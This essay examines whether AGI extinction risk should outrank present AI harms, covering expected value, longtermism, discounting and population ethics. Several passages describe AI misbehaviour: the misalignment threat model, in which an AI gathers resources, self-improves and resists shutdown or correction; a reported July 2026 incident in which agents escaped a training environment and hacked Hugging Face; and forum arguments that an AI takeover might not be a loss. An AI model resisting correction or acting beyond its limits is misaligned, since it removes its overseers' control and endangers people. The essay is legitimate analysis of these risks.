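# Should the risk of extinction from artificial general intelligence take priority over the harms AI does today?

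## What is the argument, and what does it compare?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Many philosophers and AI researchers think such a system could wipe out humanity, and some conclude that lowering this risk matters more than reducing the harms AI already does. Those harms include misinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy and the use of AI to pick targets in war. Critics answer that these harms are certain while extinction is conjecture, and that talk of extinction hinders efforts to deal with them. The dispute is about ethics as well as facts, because much of what extinction would destroy is the lives of people not yet born.

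Some definitions of AGI are more demanding than others. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) defines it as human-level performance or better "in a wide variety of cognitive tasks". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) requires only that systems perform well across a wide range of tasks, much as humans do. On a generous reading of either definition, AGI arguably exists already. A definition that requires AI to do "nearly all cognitive work" is harder to meet, so a forecast of AGI means little unless readers know which definition the forecaster used.

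Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined the term as any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A worldwide tyranny that never ended could therefore qualify, even with billions of people still alive. Swoboda and colleagues note that the public argument about AI has mostly narrowed to extinction, and the premises below also concern extinction.

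### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. AGI may arrive within a stated horizon, such as 10 or 20 years.
2. If AGI arrives, it may cause human extinction.
3. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations.
4. Effort now can lower the chance of that extinction.
5. The harms that AI systems already in use do are far smaller than the loss in premise 3.
6. Therefore the next unit of effort should go to reducing extinction risk.

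The conclusion does not follow from the premises as stated. "May" covers a chance of one in three and a chance of one in a billion. Premise 4 is true even if a lifetime's work would shift the odds only slightly. Premise 5 compares a loss that might never come with harms that are happening now, so the difference in size alone can't settle which should take priority. The argument needs a rule for weighing size against likelihood, and its defenders propose maximising expected value.

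Premise 3 also contains two claims. The first is that the death of everyone alive would be a terrible loss, and almost any moral view supports it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contrasts extinction, which is global and permanent, with the side effects of a new drug, which are local. The second is that counting all later generations makes the loss vastly larger, but this holds only for someone who counts possible future people much as they count present ones. The second claim draws on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a stronger version, that effects on the far future are the most important factor in how good our options are.

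In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead lists four ethical questions that strongly affect the answer. He holds that it matters that people exist in the future, that each further period of flourishing adds no less value than the one before, that we should not discount future benefits, and that we should maximise expected value in one-off gambles with low probabilities and high stakes. None of the four questions is about AI, so a reader could accept every forecast the technologists make and still reject the conclusion by disagreeing with Beckstead on one of these questions.

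### Expected value and the two products

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a health ministry can fund one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 5 lives. The second has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving none, so its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 lives. A ministry that maximises expected value would fund the second programme, even though it would most likely save nobody. People who are uncomfortable with that choice will probably be uncomfortable with the argument about AGI for the same reason.

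Probability here means the confidence a reasonable person should have given the available evidence. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), gives the example of a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. Someone who can't tell should stay out if the expected harm of going in exceeds the expected benefit. Similarly, the lack of any track record for AGI doesn't justify treating the probability of extinction as zero, though it makes any specific figure hard to defend.

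Bostrom measures the seriousness of a risk by how many people it threatens, how badly it would affect them and how likely it is. In the 2002 paper he added that a risk is more serious, other things equal, if our actions can make its probability much greater or smaller. That last consideration is tractability, the fraction of a problem that a given amount of extra effort removes, and it has to enter the comparison on both sides:

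**Expected good from extinction work** = P(AGI within horizon) × P(extinction given AGI) × size of loss × fraction of the risk removed

**Expected good from present-harm work** = size of present harms × fraction removed

The second product has no probability term because the harms are already occurring, though their size is also uncertain. Both products need to use the same unit, such as lives, and assume the same amount of effort, such as another million dollars or another researcher for a year. Since present harms recur, their size has to cover the whole period the effort would affect; a single year's total would understate them. The fraction of extinction risk removed can come from lowering either probability. Slower development of AI lowers the chance of AGI within the horizon, while better methods of controlling AI lower the chance of extinction if AGI comes.

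The argument compares how much good additional money would do on each problem, so the larger problem doesn't automatically take priority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected loss from AGI is 1,000 units and the loss from present harms is 10. If another million dollars would remove a millionth of the first problem or a thousandth of the second, it would prevent 0.001 units of loss from AGI or 0.01 from present harms. Spending on present harms would then do ten times as much good, even though the problem is a hundred times smaller. If the same money instead removed one part in ten thousand of the extinction risk, it would prevent 0.1 units of loss, ten times as much as spending on present harms. Defenders of the argument assume that the expected loss from AGI is so large that extinction work would do more good under any plausible difference in tractability.

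Which problem should come first can also change as funding changes. Early grants in a neglected field tend to pay for its most useful work, so each further million removes a smaller fraction of the problem. The claim that extinction risk comes first is therefore about where the next million should go, given where earlier money went, and it is compatible with spending a good deal on both.

Another limit is that Beckstead compares reducing existential risk with the most cost-effective health programmes in poor countries, which he thinks might reasonably be the best alternative use of the money. Work on present AI harms may be far from the best alternative, so reducing extinction risk could do more good than that work for the same money and still do less than the health programmes.

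### From AGI to extinction

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two ways AI might end humanity. In the first, people misuse AI or have an accident with it, and the main worry is weapons of mass destruction. Small groups could use a model to learn how to make a deadly pathogen, which only experts used to know, and the cost of synthesising genes keeps falling. They cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

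The second route, which gets more attention in the literature, is misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests. The argument starts from the difficulty of specifying exactly what we want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. The next claim is that a capable system with almost any final goal would have reason to stay in operation, gather resources and keep its goals unchanged, because each of these would help it achieve that goal. A further assumption is that the system can improve its own design, that each improvement makes the next one easier, and that it ends up far more capable than any human. If its operators then tried to switch it off or correct it, it would resist and could out-plan them. The system would not need to be malicious to kill people. In Bostrom's 2002 illustration, a superintelligence told to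 solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Every step in that chain is open to dispute, and P(extinction given AGI) has to reflect the doubts about all of them. The misuse route might not require AGI at all, since a group might cause extinction by making a plague with the help of a less capable model. The first product leaves out that risk, so it understates the total risk of extinction from AI.

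### Why "narrow AI" is a loose label

People often describe this dispute as one between future AGI and present "narrow" AI. That made sense in 2018, when *AGI Safety Literature Review* contrasted AGI with "today's AI systems that solve only narrow sets of tasks". It still fits some present harms, where specialised software does what its users want. One example is Lavender, a tool cited in The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*. According to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli army used it to develop its kill lists early in the war in Gaza.

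But general-purpose models now do harm as well. The journalist Jesse Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got out of a training environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. Its chief rival, Anthropic, also announced a breach, and the two companies' announcements came about a week apart. The German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch had already complained in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that AGI was drawing outsized attention "while highly capable models already demand urgent governance".

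So "present harms" has to mean harms from AI systems already in use, specialised or general. Some events therefore belong on both sides of the comparison. The July hacks are a present harm because they did damage, and they also bear on premise 2 because they involved systems acting outside the limits their makers had set.

### How the dispute developed

Bostrom's 2002 paper listed possible causes of sudden extinction roughly in order of likelihood and put "badly programmed superintelligence" only fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. His "Astronomical Waste", published a year later, concluded that for utilitarians of a certain kind, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", as quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*.

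Bostrom's 2013 paper turned this into a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for setting priorities and conceded that there are other moral ends. He thought so many people might yet live that even a minute cut in the risk could outweigh saving a billion lives. Even some longtermists dispute the rule. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill co-wrote, argues that many other ways of improving the long-run future rival reducing existential risk in expected value.

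In 2013 Bostrom named machine intelligence alongside biotechnology and nanotechnology, but many longtermists now regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out, doubts about the danger from AI therefore affect the case for longtermism generally, and how longtermism ranks against work on poverty, health and climate.

The argument reached a wide audience in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google that May to speak freely about the danger. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

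Those last signatures strongly influenced the reply. Swoboda and colleagues collect the main examples. An editorial in *Nature* complained that doomsday talk let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called it a diversion by people who had invested in AI companies. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that the extinction claim was "very unlikely and speculative" and took attention from more important things. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that the unknowns multiply so fast as forecasts reach further ahead that planning around them is impractical. This challenges premise 4 as much as premises 1 and 2, because effort aimed at a future nobody can describe may not remove any of the risk.

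The dispute intensified again on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation in a thread on X. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as writing that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, in International Business Times, reports that he told CNN that current systems carry no risk of extinction, and that he fears one that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, supported him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

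Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier warnings of this sort since 2023. A similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's drew more than 100 million. Politicians as far apart as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders also voiced alarm. Lichtenberg rightly adds that the larger audience is no evidence that the claim is truer than when Leike made it.

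Some critics questioned the motive behind the warnings. In the summary of her interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru called them "a ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt by the companies to get rules written in their own favour, and said that existing law should hold the companies liable. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested and had nothing to gain. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) responded to the general charge. He said that AI experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. His response is a good answer to the accusation of bad faith, but it doesn't settle whether the worried people are right.

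Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, accepts that they are sincere. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he credits Coxon with showing what people inside the laboratories think, and he expects superintelligence eventually. But he writes that he has never seen a careful account of how a superintelligent machine, even one with a motive, would manage to kill every human. He also thinks a decade of talk about extinction has made things worse by drawing investment to the companies it warns about. If he is right about that, some work meant to reduce the risk of extinction increases it.

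Other critics would not argue in these terms. The Nation complains that speculation about AI out of control helps us avoid thinking about AI "fully obedient to its human masters". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects less to the probabilities than to a framing that lets the people who build the technology decide what counts as expertise about it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed treating AI as a transformative but "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, rather than as something akin to a separate species. After Coxon's resignation, they called the extinction warnings sincere but mistaken, and counterproductive for safety. Yet they agree with those giving the warnings that governments spend far too little on preparing for catastrophes such as pandemics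 and large cyberattacks, which AI can make worse. They would fund defences against those dangers regardless of what happens with superintelligence.

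## How much would be lost if humanity went extinct?

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he believed the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

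If only the dead count, he is plainly wrong. With about 8 billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills just 80 million more. But Parfit was thinking about what comes afterwards. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If we squeezed its whole possible history into a day, we would have lived through less than a second of it. After the first war, 80 million survivors could rebuild, and their descendants could have the rest of the day. After the second, nobody could. (If the survivors could never recover, the gap would mostly close, since the first war would be an existential catastrophe too.)

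Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to extinction because it cuts off a vast amount of happiness. Others care little about the sum of happiness, but would mourn the science, art and progress towards a just world that later centuries would have brought. This second reason doesn't depend on how many people live in those centuries. It is also very hard to quantify, so the well-known estimates are based on the utilitarian reason and count lives.

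### Bostrom's figures

Bostrom's 2013 paper starts from Parfit's figure of a billion years. Suppose a billion people, an eighth of today's population, live on Earth at any one time throughout that period. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a century each, which is more than a million times the number of people alive now.

He then drops the assumption that we stay on Earth. If people settle the reachable universe, he estimates at least 10^34 years of life, or 10^32 lives. If most future minds run on computers, he estimates at least 10^52 lives.

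The best-known line in the paper combines the smallest of these totals, 10^16 lives, with a reduction in risk of one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8. Lowering the risk by that much saves, in expectation, 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that humanity then lasts the full billion years, and any later dangers would shrink the figure.

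A second calculation in the same paper is wrong. Bostrom gives the total of 10^52 only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10^50 expected lives. He then considers cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-20. The gain should be 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives, but he gives it as a hundred billion times a billion, or 10^20, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. The correction will change few minds, because anyone who accepts the method was presumably already convinced by 10^20.

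### How many lives should we expect?

Calculating an expected value requires judging how likely each possible future is, not just totaling the lives in one of them. Greaves and MacAskill attempt this in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, starting with how long humanity might last. Judging by our species' record so far, we would last at least another 87,000 years on average if only natural causes could end us. Estimates of how long mammal species typically last range from half a million to 6 million years. Even 87,000 years, at 10 billion lives per century, would mean nearly 9 trillion more lives, about a thousand times the present population.

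They take six scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021):

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
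| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

Greaves and MacAskill don't assign a probability to every row, because they think it would make little difference. The totals are so far apart that the largest future anyone takes seriously accounts for nearly all the expected lives. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^-4 × 10^36 = 10^32 expected lives, and dividing the other 99.99% differently among smaller futures hardly changes the total. Even a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves it.

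"The Case for Strong Longtermism" concludes that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10^24. Since some readers will distrust a number that depends on a small chance of galactic settlement, the paper also uses a low estimate of 10^18 and a "restricted" one of 10^14, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. Newberry's estimate is far higher, at about 10^30, compared with the roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived. It falls only to 10^28 under extreme pessimism about the more expansive scenarios.

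One weakness of these figures is that they base lives per century on how many people a place could support, which may exceed how many would live there. Rich societies tend to have few children, and Greaves and MacAskill mention the conjecture that the world's population will level off around 2100 and then decline indefinitely. A civilisation able to fill the galaxy might also choose not to. The restricted estimate therefore deserves the most attention, because an argument that works at 10^14 lives doesn't depend on interstellar travel.

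### The comparison with bednets

Greaves and MacAskill compare work on the far future with insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance over the coming century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. That billion lowers the risk by 0.001 × 0.01 = 10^-5, so each $100 lowers it by 10^-12. If there are 10^24 lives ahead, $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. If there are 10^14, it does as much good as saving 100, which is still 4,000 times as much as $100 spent on bednets.

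On these assumptions, AI spending and bednets would save the same number of lives per dollar if the future held only 25 billion lives, about three times the present population. The conclusion therefore holds even if the estimate of future lives is far too high. It is more sensitive to errors in the other two numbers, for which Greaves and MacAskill concede there is no hard quantitative evidence. They calculate that if there were 10^14 future lives and a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk, $100 of AI spending would save 0.001 lives, fewer than the same amount spent on bednets. They find this combination of assumptions unreasonable but acknowledge that the issue is contentious.

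On the restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, spending on dangers with better data saves fewer lives per dollar than spending on AI. Spending $100 on preparing for pandemics saves 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than spending it on bednets, and spending $100 on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003. AI's clear advantage on this estimate depends on the guesses about AI, because the size of the future isn't enough to produce it.

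### Does a life count for less because it comes later?

All these totals count a life in the distant future the same as a life today. But economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At an annual rate r, a life t years ahead has a present weight of 1/(1 + r)^t. The last column below applies this discount to the restricted future of 10^14 lives, spread evenly over a million years.

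| Annual rate | Weight of a life 500 years ahead | Such lives that equal one today | Present value of the 10^14 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 10^14 |
| 0.1% | 0.61 | 1.6 | about 10^11 |
| 3% | 0.00000038 | 2.6 million | about 3 × 10^9 |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, the whole future is worth about 3 billion lives, fewer than the number of people alive now, and spending on bednets does more good than spending on AI under the same assumptions about AI. At 0.1%, AI spending still does more good, but by a factor of 4 instead of 4,000. Assuming a larger future doesn't strengthen the case for AI spending much, because most of the extra lives come so late. Light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and at 0.1% a year, a life that far in the future counts for about 4 × 10^-44 of a life today. Greaves and MacAskill therefore call a zero rate "near-essential" to their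 argument.

Greaves and MacAskill mean the rate of pure time preference, which is caring less about a life merely because it comes later. They report that moral philosophers almost universally reject it. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, lists Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Parfit among those who defended treating all times impartially. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% favoured a zero rate.

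Parfit imagined leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The delay doesn't excuse whoever left it. He thought that people who discount for time usually have some other reason, which they should state directly. One such reason is that later generations may be richer, so an extra dollar would do less for them. Another is that money we spend now could have earned a return. Neither reason makes a death in 500 years less bad than a death next year.

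The chance that humanity won't survive is another of these reasons, and people easily mistake it for time preference because the numbers can match. If humanity faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, it would have a 61% chance of lasting 500 years, the same as the weight in the table. But someone who discounts for that risk gives people in the distant future less weight only because they may not exist. Her discount would change with the evidence, and work that lowered the yearly risk would make later lives count for more in her calculation. How much other dangers reduce the expected future is a separate dispute.

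A more sympathetic case for favouring the present is that most of us think it is permissible to care more about our own children than about strangers, and perhaps more about our contemporaries than about people thousands of years away. Parfit had some sympathy with this, but he thought the weight we give to distant people should stop falling somewhere above zero, because we owe something even to strangers. If distant lives counted for a thousandth as much as ours, 10^14 lives would count as 10^11, and AI spending would again be better by a factor of 4.

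### The cost of delay

Counting future lives at full weight also affects how fast technology should advance. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives we lose by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and we would lose more than 10^13 potential lives with every second of delay. With digital minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. These estimates seem to favor developing technology as fast as possible.

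Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because delay would lose a small part of the future while extinction would lose all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled universe lasted just one billion, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1% of that time. By the same reasoning, a ten-year pause in AI development would lose one hundred-millionth of the future, so it would be worth it if it cut the risk by more than one millionth of a percentage point.

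This conclusion depends on the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains. On that view, the gain to people not yet born can outweigh whatever the living lose by waiting. The conclusion also requires the pause itself to be safe. If AI would have protected us from some other danger, such as a pandemic, ten years without that protection could easily add more than a millionth of a percentage point to the risk. Bostrom also thought the argument could tolerate some discounting, which can be true only if the rate is very low or settlement happens very early. At 3% a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for less than 10^-128 of a life today.

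In 2003, "astronomical waste" referred to the value lost by settling space late. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers who now use the phrase to argue for longtermism typically mean the value lost if space is never settled or is settled badly.

### What if AI systems outlive us?

An AI that killed everyone might build a civilisation of its own, whereas an asteroid would leave nobody to build one. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so on his definition our species could die out without an existential catastrophe, provided that whatever replaced us fulfilled the same potential. Greaves and MacAskill likewise count any descendants with at least comparable moral status as human, whether or not they are biological. They point out that an AI takeover need not make the future population small. The AI could settle the stars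 in pursuit of its goals, and might create a vast workforce of other AIs, whose lives could go well or badly.

In 2025 a writer on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers) used this possibility to argue against delaying AI. The writer argued that an asteroid that wiped out humanity would destroy the whole value of the human future, while an AI takeover would destroy that value minus the value of the AIs' future. The total view counts well-being wherever it occurs, so it gives no reason to assume that the AIs' future would be worth less than ours. If the two were worth about the same, a delay would gain almost nothing for the long run and would mainly affect people alive today, some of whom would die waiting for cures. The writer agreed that killing everyone would be a disaster for the people killed, but suspected that those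 who would still delay AI for the sake of the far future valued the human species for its own sake.

One reply is that the AIs might not be conscious, in which case their civilisation would contain no well-being. The superintelligence in Bostrom's example, which turns the solar system into a calculating device, might be like this. But the largest estimates, 10^52 and 10^45, count digital minds, so people who rely on them must accept that some computers could be conscious. They can consistently hold that these AIs wouldn't be, but they need an argument for it.

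Critics on the forum put more weight on values. Each human generation passes its genes and culture to the next, so our descendants will probably care about much of what we do. An AI might care about none of it. The writer answered that AIs learn from human data, and that we know too little to say whose future would contain more well-being. This is a weak reason for treating the two futures as equally good. AIs that had taken over in this way would also have killed 8 billion people, which is some evidence about how they would treat other minds, including any they created.

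Moderate doubt about the AIs' future doesn't change the result of the comparison with bednets. If there is a 50% chance that the AIs' future would be as good as ours and a 50% chance that it would be worthless, the expected loss halves, from 10^16 lives to 5 × 10^15 on Bostrom's smallest figure. The expected loss would disappear only if the AIs' future were as good as ours on average across all the possibilities, and nobody has shown that.

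Other critics said they simply value human civilisation more than an AI civilisation, even one with as much well-being. This position is coherent and probably common, but it gives up the impartiality of the total view. Those who hold it therefore need another reason to give people who would live millions of years from now the same weight as people alive today.

The forum argument doesn't apply to every way that AI could cause extinction. If someone used a model to design a plague that killed everyone, today's AI systems would soon stop too, because nobody would be left to run the power stations. Greaves and MacAskill think that even if AIs outlived us, it would matter enormously how good the future was. Work on the goals of AI systems could improve that future, so even someone content for AIs to succeed us would have reason to support that work.

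## Does it matter if people who would have lived never exist?

Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives, like every other total of that kind, includes lives that never begin as losses. Someone who rejects this would put the loss from extinction at about 8 billion lives. The same disagreement arises when a couple decides against having a child who would have been happy. Few people think the couple has done anything comparable to letting a child die, and many see nothing to regret at all.

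Population axiology is the study of how to rank outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. In *Population axiology*, Greaves (2017) finds that all the main theories face objections that seem serious, and explains why with several impossibility theorems. These theorems take a list of conditions that each seem compelling and prove that no theory can meet them all, so anyone who picks a view has to give up something that seemed obvious.

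### The total view

The total view treats extinction as a greater loss than other views do. The best argument for it is that it extends a rule almost everyone accepts when the population is fixed. If the same thousand people will exist whatever we do, it is better, other things equal, for them to have more total well-being. The total view applies that rule when the number of people changes too, so adding a happy life improves the world by the amount of well-being in that life. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, call this an extremely natural extension, though they understand why people resist its implications.

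The total view leads to what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. If 10 billion people have lives that each score 100, on a scale where lives above zero are worth living, their well-being adds up to 1 trillion. If 2 trillion people have lives that each score 1, their well-being adds up to 2 trillion. On the total view, the second world is better, even though every life in it is barely worth living. Parfit imagined that the people in such a world never suffer but have nothing except muzak and potatoes.

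The problem also bears on whether human extinction would be bad. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that people displace wild animals, and that land vertebrates had declined in number by an average of 28% over about forty years. If those animals' lives are barely worth living and there are enough of them, then on the total view a planet of animals could be better than a planet of people. One way to avoid this conclusion is to rank higher goods, such as understanding and friendship, above any quantity of simple pleasure. But on the simplest version of that ranking, even a tiny amount of a higher good outweighs any amount of a lower one, which is also hard to believe.

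### Making people happy or making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson, whom Greaves and Ord quote, expressed the opposing intuition this way: "we are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." A person-affecting view turns this into the principle that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. We can say who lost something when a woman dies at thirty, but not when she is never conceived.

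A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread* on extinction doubted that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing, and so, from an impartial standpoint, didn't mind whether humanity ended in 500 years or 600. On this view, extinction through falling birth rates would be no great moral catastrophe. Sudden extinction would still be terrible because it would kill everyone alive, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse.

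Parfit's non-identity problem is the hardest case for person-affecting views. Suppose a country can either use up its natural resources or conserve them. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The choice also affects which jobs people take, whom they meet and when they conceive, so nobody alive after two centuries would have existed if the country had conserved. Their lives are poor but worth living, so using up the resources has not made any of them worse off. A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that the policy's effect on them is not bad, which most people find absurd.

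"Wide" person-affecting views try to fix this problem by pairing each member of the smaller population with a member of the larger and comparing how well off the two are, whoever they happen to be. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* uses this comparison to extend its argument about AI. If the future population would be vast with or without an AI takeover, then on wide views it matters how well those lives go, even though an empty future is at worst neutral. So a person-affecting view removes the astronomical loss if everyone dies and nothing follows, but it may not if AIs take our place. However, this reply pairs a human who never lives with an AI that does, which is odd for a view whose appeal was its concern for particular people.

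### The asymmetry

Narveson's slogan looks wrong when the lives are miserable. Nearly everyone thinks a couple has a strong reason to wait if they know that any child they conceive this year would have a short life of constant pain. The procreation asymmetry combines the two judgements, holding that adding a bad life makes the world worse but adding a good one doesn't make it better.

The philosopher Johann Frick defends this view with an analogy to promises. We have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Similarly, we have reason to make sure that any child we create is happy, but no reason to create happy children. *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that Frick conflates the idea that a reason concerns an individual with the idea that it applies only if that individual exists. If a reason can concern an individual without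 depending on that individual's existence, we could have reason to create a happy child for that child's own sake.

The asymmetry also seems to recommend extinction. Among the billions of people still to come, some will be miserable. If their misery counts against creating them and everyone else's happiness counts for nothing, it would be better to stop having children. Mogensen answers that this assumes a bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing, and that defenders of the asymmetry have independent reason to deny it. But the same reasoning makes it difficult for them to call extinction a loss. His example uses two people and three possible outcomes:

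| Outcome | Afryea's well-being | Beom-seok's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

Afryea exists in outcomes A, B and C, but Beom-seok exists only in B and C. C is better than B, because the same two people exist in both and in C they are equal and have more between them. C is not better than A, because it only adds Beom-seok's good life, which is supposed to be neutral. So B can't be better than A either, or C would be better than A too. Yet Afryea has more in B than in A, and the only other difference is that Beom-seok exists. Adding his supposedly neutral life has cancelled a real gain. Philosophers call this "greedy" neutrality, and it means that billions of neutral future lives could cancel whatever else makes survival good.

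The philosopher Teruji Thomas stresses that uncertainty makes the asymmetry harder to defend. Any child might turn out to be miserable, and if only that possibility counts, every birth is a bad gamble. Defenders therefore need to explain how a child's likely happiness can offset this risk without also being a reason to have the child.

### Critical levels and critical ranges

A critical-level view adds up well-being as the total view does, but avoids the repugnant conclusion by first subtracting a fixed amount, c, from each person's lifetime well-being. If c is 10, each of the 2 trillion people who score 1 counts as −9, so their world ranks far below the smaller, happier one.

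The subtraction leads to a conclusion that many people find worse than the one it avoids. A hundred people who score 8 contribute 100 × (8 − 10) = −200, while ten people who score −5 contribute 10 × (−5 − 10) = −150. By this count, it would be better to create the ten people, whose lives are not worth living, than the hundred, whose lives are worth living.

On the critical-level view, whether extinction is a loss depends on whether the welfare of future lives averages above or below c. If c is 10 and future lives average 50, each counts for 40, and the loss is still astronomical. If they average 9, extinction prevents an astronomical harm. Mogensen applies this to the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy of emulated human minds, in which copies that last minutes or hours do most of the labor. Lives that short would probably fall below c, so a future that is wonderful on the total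 view could be a moral catastrophe on the critical-level view.

Nobody knows exactly where c should be, and a critical-range view uses a band instead, say from 0 to 10. Adding a life inside the band makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. This preserves some of Narveson's neutrality without a sharp line between lives that improve the world and lives that worsen it. But one outcome is better than another only if it is better at every c in the band. Suppose 10^14 future lives would average 5. At c = 0 they add 5 × 10^14 to the value of survival, and at c = 10 they subtract as much. If each of the 8 billion people now alive would lose 50 units through extinction, that adds only 4 × 10^11 to the value of survival, too little to change either result. On this view, therefore, survival is not better than killing everyone. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population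 Ethics*, rejects the view's starting point, arguing that a difference in numbers alone, even within some range, doesn't prevent us from measuring two populations on one scale.

An alternative to adding up well-being is the average view, on which the better outcome has the higher average well-being across everyone who ever lives. This view implies that a world of people in torment would be improved by adding more people who suffer slightly less. The number of future people may also still matter greatly on this view. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that when enough beings exist regardless of our choice, the average view ranks options much as a critical-level view would, with the critical level c close to those beings' average well-being. Most creatures that have ever lived on land were wild animals. If their well-being averaged about zero, the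 average view would treat extinction much as the total view does.

### Reasons that do not depend on adding lives

Some philosophers think extinction would be far worse than 8 billion deaths, even without counting unborn people's happiness. Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thought much of what they do would lose its point. A scientist looking for a cancer cure that is decades away would have little reason to continue. We depend on successors to carry on what we value, so the prospect of extinction makes our lives worse before it happens.

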